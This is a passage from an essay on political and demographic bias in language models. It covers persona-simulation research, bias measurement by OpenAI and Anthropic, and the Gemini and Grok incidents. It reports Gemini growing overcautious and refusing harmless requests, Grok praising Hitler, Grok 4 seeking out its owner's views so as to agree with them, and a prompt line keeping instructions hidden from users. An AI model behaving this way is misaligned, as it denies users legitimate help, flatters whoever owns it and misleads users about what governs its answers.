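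*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found the opposite error: models often gave very similar answers for groups that differed substantially among people. The type of group may matter. Four of the six groups in the Pew test were political, and readers can infer a lot about someone's economic views from "very conservative" but less from a label such as an age bracket. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) fits this explanation. It tested eight post-trained models, most of them open, and found that their free text preserved a persona's gender and country but dropped its age and social class.

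### Speaking as a group or about it

People seldom state their own identity when they write online. A phrase such as "a blind person" may come from a sighted writer at least as often as from a blind one, so a model asked to answer as a blind person could be imitating what sighted people write about blind people. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 Americans and 16 identities. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating the group, then checked which set was closer to the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models.

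One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in America today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders than to those of members in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for white people may be due to their rarely mentioning their race, which leaves others to write about it. On immigration, GPT-4 playing a person with impaired vision brought up being unable to see images of crowds at the border, as if blindness were the main influence on the person's politics. The resemblance to outsiders didn't appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

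The models' answers were also less varied than people's on almost every measure. In a hundred answers to a question, the two OpenAI models tended to use only three of the five points on a scale. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't solve this. GPT-4 started producing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants, probably because names are attached to what people write about themselves.

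These models are old, but Wang and colleagues expect the faults to last as long as developers train models to predict ordinary web text. Newer evidence partly supports this prediction. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that current leading models playing personas reproduced the direction and rough size of human differences by job role and education, but also added a small difference between men and women that was absent from the human data. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's answers stayed too uniform even when the prompt described how an individual had behaved.

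An identity label can even make a model's answers less like those of the group it names. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts that people of known gender, age, race and education had also rated. Without a label, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. With a label, the tuned models tended to move closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most of all on offensiveness. These shifts almost cancelled out, so a researcher looking only at the average would have concluded that labels made little difference. Instruction tuning may cause this asymmetry, since the base versions did not show it.

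One of their examples has the same structure as the landlord poll. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment about abortion laws was, and the two groups gave the same average rating. The men all chose one of two adjacent ratings towards the middle of the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Eight raters are too few to establish how men and women differ, but no single rating could have represented those four women.

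### Training on survey answers

If labels mislead a model because its training text seldom connects opinions with the people who hold them, developers could supply text that does. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. They trained four open base models on 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups. For each question and group, the training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence

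Σ hᵢ × log(hᵢ / pᵢ)

where hᵢ is the share of the group that chose option i and pᵢ is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is severe when the model almost rules out an answer that many people gave. The steered model in the landlord example would incur an infinite penalty, because it gave "not at all" a probability of zero and a quarter of landlords chose it. This method therefore trains the model to reproduce disagreement as well as the average.

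They then tested the models on OpinionQA and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. These are the distances between people's answers and those of the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
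| A fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The last row shows roughly the best result any model could achieve, since even two samples from the same group differ by chance. Fine-tuning closed about 40% of the remaining gap on OpinionQA and half of it on the other survey.

A model could improve like this by getting closer to Americans in general while ignoring the group in the prompt. Suh and colleagues checked for this using six levels of education. People's opinions differ more the further apart their education levels are. The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B reproduced this pattern, although its training covered only two of the levels. The original model showed no sign of the pattern, but the test may have understated its ability, because base models handle lettered answer options badly. Fine-tuning also improved the model's results about as much for age groups, which were not in its training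 data, as for the groups it was trained on.

This is the best evidence that steering can work, but it applies to a model that predicts percentages. SubPOP contains no written answers, so it can't teach a model how landlords talk, and the result is a polling tool, not an assistant. This approach is also getting harder to improve. The researchers estimate that reducing the distance to 0.07 for another model, Mistral 7B, would take 25 times as much survey data.

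Later work has looked for cheaper data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, fine-tuned on a small pilot sample from a survey about COVID-19 misinformation. This balanced matching individuals, overall percentages and the relationships between answers better than prompting or statistical corrections did, though the quality varied between parts of the population. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from anonymised public records of people's behaviour. Assigning the personas accurately to demographic groups substantially improved the simulations, so the researchers still needed to know who belonged to which group.

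### What steering offers a dissatisfied user

The defender of the companies can fairly object that most of these tests are harder than what users need. A landlord who wants a different briefing doesn't need an accurate simulation of landlords. He or she can say "I think rent limits discourage building, so make that case", and assistants usually comply with such requests. Many of the failures arose because a model had to infer opinions from a label, which isn't necessary when users state their opinions.

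This is a good reply for people who know what they think, but it may not cover every combination of views. Debevc and colleagues told open models to answer the Political Compass test as supporters of each of its four corners. These are the shares of Gemma 3 27B's answers that pointed in the requested direction. Guessing would give 50%.

| Persona | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
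| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% |

Across the seven larger models, the authoritarian-left persona averaged 74% on economic statements and 48% on social ones. About half the prompts described the persona's principles in some detail, so missing information can't fully explain the gap. A user who wanted both more redistribution and stricter public morals would have got help with the first and almost none with the second. The models were small or medium-sized and the questionnaire is crude, but the result suggests a default can be easy to override in one direction and hard to override in another.

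The reply also doesn't help people who haven't formed an opinion and may not notice that there is a default to replace. Those who do notice might try a label, such as "write it for someone like me, a retired nurse who rents". The model then has to guess what such a person thinks, and how well it guesses depends on the group. In the tests by Santurkar and colleagues and by Occhipinti and colleagues, labels improved the match for groups that models matched badly by default no more than for other groups, or made it worse. Steering by identity therefore tends to work worst for the people who most need an alternative to the default.

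A developer could reduce that inequality by training on survey data, but would have to decide which groups to include, and whether to count a retired nurse who rents as a renter, a nurse or a pensioner. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that a model which adapts well to its user's group could increase polarisation and create echo chambers.

An undecided user would probably do better to ask what shares of renters and landlords support rent limits, and what reasons each side gives. Post-trained models are better at estimating opinions than at acting them out, and the answer would include the landlords' arguments even if the user hadn't thought to ask for them.

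## What happened when developers corrected a skew

People who defend models as mirrors of society can argue that a company imposes values only when it edits the ones its model inherited. Google and xAI have both made corrections to their products, Gemini and Grok, that went badly wrong in public, so their experience is a good test of this view.

A developer can correct a skew by training the model further or by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. A change to the system prompt is quick to make and easy to undo, and it affects only the products that use that prompt. Training changes the model itself, so it also affects business customers who supply their own instructions.

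### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes the outrage over Gemini's pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and its apparent refusal to draw white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people.

Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president who oversaw Google Search, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The dog walker's appearance is a residual default, since the user hasn't specified it and the model has to draw somebody. Without correction, an image model tends to draw whoever was most common in its training pictures.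 Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people instead.

Raghavan blamed tuning that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and a model that over time became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the bias was "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures, according to Michigan Public (2024).

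Google chose the target of this correction and explained it to users only after the pictures had spread. The word "tuned" could mean that Google had trained the model differently or that it had added instructions to users' requests, so an outsider can't tell which kind of correction failed.

Whether Google should have left the earlier default alone depends on the request. The default was hard to justify when someone asked for a dog walker, because a long run of white dog walkers isn't more accurate than a varied one, but it was much easier to justify when someone asked for a Viking. And if a user asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's own examples, the user had already specified race. Gemini's worst mistakes came from applying the correction where history or the user had already determined how people should look. Someone could object to those pictures and still think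 that Google was right to vary the dog walkers.

Google had plenty of money and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment, yet it missed cases that users found within weeks. A sceptic can take this as evidence that developers can't keep a correction within such limits. It is a good reason to test corrections more thoroughly than Google did, but a weaker reason to make none, since the measures Pichai promised were mostly ordinary ones that Google could have taken before the launch.

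### Grok's instructions

Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has repeatedly complained that its answers are too "woke". xAI says it aims for Grok to have "political neutrality" and be "maximally truth-seeking", according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The main changes in 2025 were to Grok's instructions.

| Date in 2025 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
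| May 14 | An employee added a line about "white genocide" in South Africa | Grok repeated the claim in public, and xAI removed the line |
| By July 6 | xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | Some answers moved to the right |
| July 7 | An update restored older instructions, by mistake according to xAI | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" |
| July 11 | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | More answers moved to the right |
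| July 15 | xAI told its new Grok 4 assistant not to rely on the views of Musk or xAI | xAI said that it would keep monitoring the model |

xAI called the May change an "unauthorized modification" that violated its guidelines and core values, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process. Someone at xAI had chosen the claim about South Africa, although the company hadn't, and one person's decision in the middle of the night was enough to put it in front of the public. This is the kind of unchecked power that worries republican theorists, and a company's good intentions don't remove it.

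xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after this, so users could read the instruction that came with the July update. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes it as telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Musk announced the update by writing that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

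*xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* reports that the company blamed the posts praising Hitler on older instructions rather than on that one. These older instructions were separate from the ones xAI had published a day earlier. They told Grok to be "maximally based", slang for stating opinions without caring who objects, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. If xAI is right, users could not tell from the published prompts which instructions Grok was following that day.

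Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The older instructions make this plausible, because a bot that copies the tone of an extremist's post will sound like an extremist. But Engadget also reported that Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted, so compliance can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* notes that the company blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. The timing supports xAI's account, though instructions can only bring out what a model has learned to write.

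The episode also had an unplanned effect on Grok 4. The model has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and sometimes answered with the "MechaHitler" meme it found there. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this fault and a second one. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said in order to agree with them.

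xAI hadn't instructed Grok 4 to search for Elon Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the system prompt asked for sources representing all sides of contentious topics, and that Grok 4 didn't consult Musk's views on the best type of mango. The likeliest explanation, which the article credits to Willison, is that the model had learned who owned xAI. So xAI probably didn't choose this deference to Musk, even though Grok was repeating the opinions of the man who ran the company. xAI then told Grok to stop looking up Musk's views, which reduced his influence over the answers.

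According to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*, the same revision also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and added, "No need to repeat this to the user". Users could read this instruction in the published prompt, but would not have learned of it just by asking Grok a question.

### Where Grok ended up

The New York Times tried to measure the effect of the changes by giving Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, and rerunning them with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's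 preferences* (2025).

Neither shift looks like a move toward neutrality on every subject, and Musk presumably didn't want the leftward one. An instruction such as "be politically incorrect" doesn't specify a position on abortion, so the model has to infer one. Some of the movement may also be noise, because rewording a prompt can easily change such answers.

The Times also tested a business version that runs without these instructions. The Decoder describes its answers as much more neutral, like those of ChatGPT or Gemini, and concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison does suggest that the instructions were the main cause of the difference. But "neutral" may be too generous for the business version, since ChatGPT has often leaned left in other tests.

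Some individual changes are easier to judge than the overall score. In June, Grok had answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Under the July 6 instructions, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. Deadliness and number of incidents are different measures, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other. Still, because studies supported the first answer, there was more reason to keep it than most defaults, and Musk's annoyance was a poor reason to change it.

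On another occasion Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's. No study could settle which threat is greatest, and the first answer had no special authority. But a balanced correction would have described several views, and this one substituted the owner's view.

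Later tests of Grok's politics gave confusing results. Grok was the outlier in the Chalmers study of the 2026 Swedish election, while the Washington Post found in June 2026 that even models with a conservative reputation leaned left. The tests used different versions and tasks. They also can't separate the effects of instructions from those of training, because xAI had released several new models by then.

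### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own models

Other companies have made quieter corrections. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, made by writing five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

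- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without a good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI didn't explain which changes in training produced the improvement.

OpenAI chose the target itself, taking the grading rules from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Its staff wrote example answers to illustrate the rules, and even those didn't score zero for bias. Users who disagree with the standard can at least read it, whereas Gemini's users couldn't read the standard behind its images before the inaccurate pictures of Vikings appeared.

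OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias, but most people don't ask about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of political answers could be biased under that estimate. The company's rules also may not cover bias that others notice, such as the left lean the Washington Post found in the later GPT-5.5.

Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, which may show how a correction can be uneven. The models may have been more likely to go along with liberals, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. OpenAI's examples include one about "racist border militarization" and one about the country "being invaded", and it isn't obvious how to make them equally charged.

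Anthropic uses both instructions and training to correct political skew in Claude. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the system prompt tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and prefer neutral terms, and that since early 2024 Anthropic has also trained its models on written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions "alongside more progressive viewpoints". Business customers can configure Claude to reflect their own values, but the model they configure has still been trained on these traits.

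To check the results, Anthropic gave six commercial and open models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as persuasive essays for each American party's health policy. A model scored well for even-handedness if it gave both sides similar depth and evidence. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for Anthropic's own models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

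Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test, although Meta had presented it as less slanted than its predecessor. Both companies could be right, since Meta measured slant and Anthropic measured equal help. Llama 4's grades also differed depending on which model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them seemed helpful but failed to engage with the request. Claude, which graded the main test, was stricter. A developer that chooses both the measure and the grader has a good deal of influence over whether its own correction looks successful.

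The test has a more basic limit as a way to detect unchosen values, because most of its requests already take a side. A model could write equally good essays for tenants and landlords when asked, and still open every ordinary briefing on rent control with a story about a displaced family.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the subtler kind of slant. In their example, GPT-5.5 wrote a 497-word critique of Christianity on request but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering a narrower critique instead. Each answer might be defensible alone, and the slant appears only when someone compares them.

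They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with roughly 1,000 prompts. For each topic in one half of the training, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning text. Gemini then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning text) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), and separately judged how helpful it was. The reward was

balance × helpfulness

where balance was highest for a score of 3. Multiplying matters because a perfectly balanced refusal then earns nothing. If the two scores were added, a model could collect half the reward by never taking up the question. The other half of the training rewarded helpfulness alone.

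Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the results on pairs of subjects such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan.

| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Qwen had an advantage because it was trained on the same list of rhetorical tricks that the grader used. The second column, which the researchers call "Helpfulness Consistency", averages the helpfulness of single answers, so it can't distinguish a model that always helps one side and never the other from a model that half-helps both. Both would score 50%. Anthropic's paired test is fairer evidence because its prompts were quite different from the training prompts. Qwen's score on that test rose from 82% to 98%.

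Grok 4.3 scored 53% on Anthropic's test, against 96% for Grok 4 six months earlier. Anthropic had run Grok 4 with its system prompt and used a different grader, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But Google's and OpenAI's newer models scored within a few points of their predecessors, so the change of grader probably doesn't explain Grok's whole 43-point drop. A missing or altered system prompt could explain it, and so could training. The score measures how evenly a model helps each side, not which side gets less help.

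Consistency training requires equal treatment of equivalent subjects, but someone has to decide which subjects are equivalent, so it may not fully avoid the problem of choosing a political position. If Reagan and Obama did different things, an honest account of one might need more caveats than an honest account of the other, and the training would penalise the difference.

The midpoint is also a choice. If Gemini's left-wing text on rent control were mild and its right-wing text extreme, the point halfway between them would lie to the right of centre. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would learn any such imbalance as its definition of "balanced". They checked several models before choosing Gemini to write the texts, but haven't tried texts written by people. A developer who used this method to remove a value nobody chose could therefore replace it with one that came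 from Gemini.

The training used about a thousand prompts on political balance, but it also changed answers it wasn't aimed at. Qwen's choices between American policies became more centrist. In forced choices between lives, it had valued every non-white group below white people, and after training the values were much closer to equal. Most people would welcome that change, if it is real. But Khan and colleagues found that a similar ranking in GPT-4o disappeared once the model could answer that it had no preference, so Qwen's forced choices may be a poor guide to how it would otherwise behave.

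In a related test, instructions alone did less well than training had. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, the answers became more balanced and less helpful at roughly the same rate. This suggests that a prompt can make answers more balanced by making the model more cautious. The test doesn't prove that training works better for Claude, because the training experiment used a different and much smaller model.

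### The American order on neutrality

A customer can also demand a correction. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order on which language models federal agencies may buy. Its first example of the problem it is meant to correct is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Gizmodo's *Can MechaHitler pass Trump's anti-woke AI test?* says this apparently refers to Gemini. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy, whereas Google said an adjustment had affected the wrong cases.

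The order's ban on intentionally encoded judgments treats inherited and deliberate slants differently. An image model that drew every doctor as white because most doctors in its training pictures were white might comply, while a developer who noticed this and varied the doctors would have to disclose the change. The order's separate requirement that tools be neutral could apply to both. But the order lists "unconscious bias" among the concepts that make up DEI, so a cautious vendor might decide that keeping an inherited stereotype was safer than correcting it. The vendor could also argue that correcting it was safer, since the order condemns discrimination by race or sex.

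The government chose this target and has since changed its wording. The order calls DEI an ideological dogma. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in December 2025 restated the principle without that example. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, put DEI back into a draft contract clause, as Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's new draft AI procurement clause could mean* (2026) explains. A revised draft required models to be "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

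*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to parts of the revised clause, including the neutrality principles. GSA issued its contract language in October anyway, before formal rulemaking. The language took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon issued its own guidance that month, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

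Agencies must request some documents from every vendor, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model. They may also request system prompts and the results of bias tests. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this lets vendors assess themselves, and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation was among those that complained to the budget office about Grok, citing its posts on "white genocide" and the Holocaust. By March 2026 the government had nevertheless expanded its use of Grok, which was available on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users. Hickok has a stake in that complaint, but the expansion contrasts clearly with the order's treatment of Gemini, which suggests that the effect of a neutrality standard depends a lot on who enforces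 it.

The order could also affect people who never deal with the government, because a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's publication of its even-handedness results to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic was already training for even-handedness before the order, so the pressure may have changed what it published more than how it trained its models.

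### Whether a correction or knowledge makes the decision

One reading of these cases is that correcting a skew turns an accident into a decision. Before Google tuned Gemini, how a dog walker looked in its images depended on millions of pictures that nobody had arranged. Afterwards it depended partly on a policy written by people at Google. This reading explains why Musk's fixes seem worse than an inherited lean of the same size. It also appeals for a practical reason, since a rule against changing inherited opinions would stop an owner from rewriting an answer overnight.

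On the other reading, the company makes its decision earlier, when it learns about the skew. Raghavan described Google's tuning as a response to known problems with image generators. Once Google knew about them, leaving the pictures alone would also have been a choice that Google had to justify, just as Miller's Y must answer for a door he was supposed to check. On this reading, the company is already responsible before it corrects anything, and a correction can add to that responsibility by introducing new faults.

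Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions support the second reading. The searches were plausibly an accident until users noticed them. If xAI had read the reports and kept the behaviour, few people would have accepted that it wasn't imposing a view just because it hadn't changed anything. In this case, the rule against interference would have protected the owner's influence, which the correction limited.

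On the second reading, responsibility begins with knowledge, so a company can avoid it by not testing for bias. Companies that publish bias tests expose themselves to complaints that competitors who don't test escape. An agency can remove some of the advantage of not testing by asking a vendor for its test results. For everyone else, the company has to be answerable for what a reasonable test would have found.
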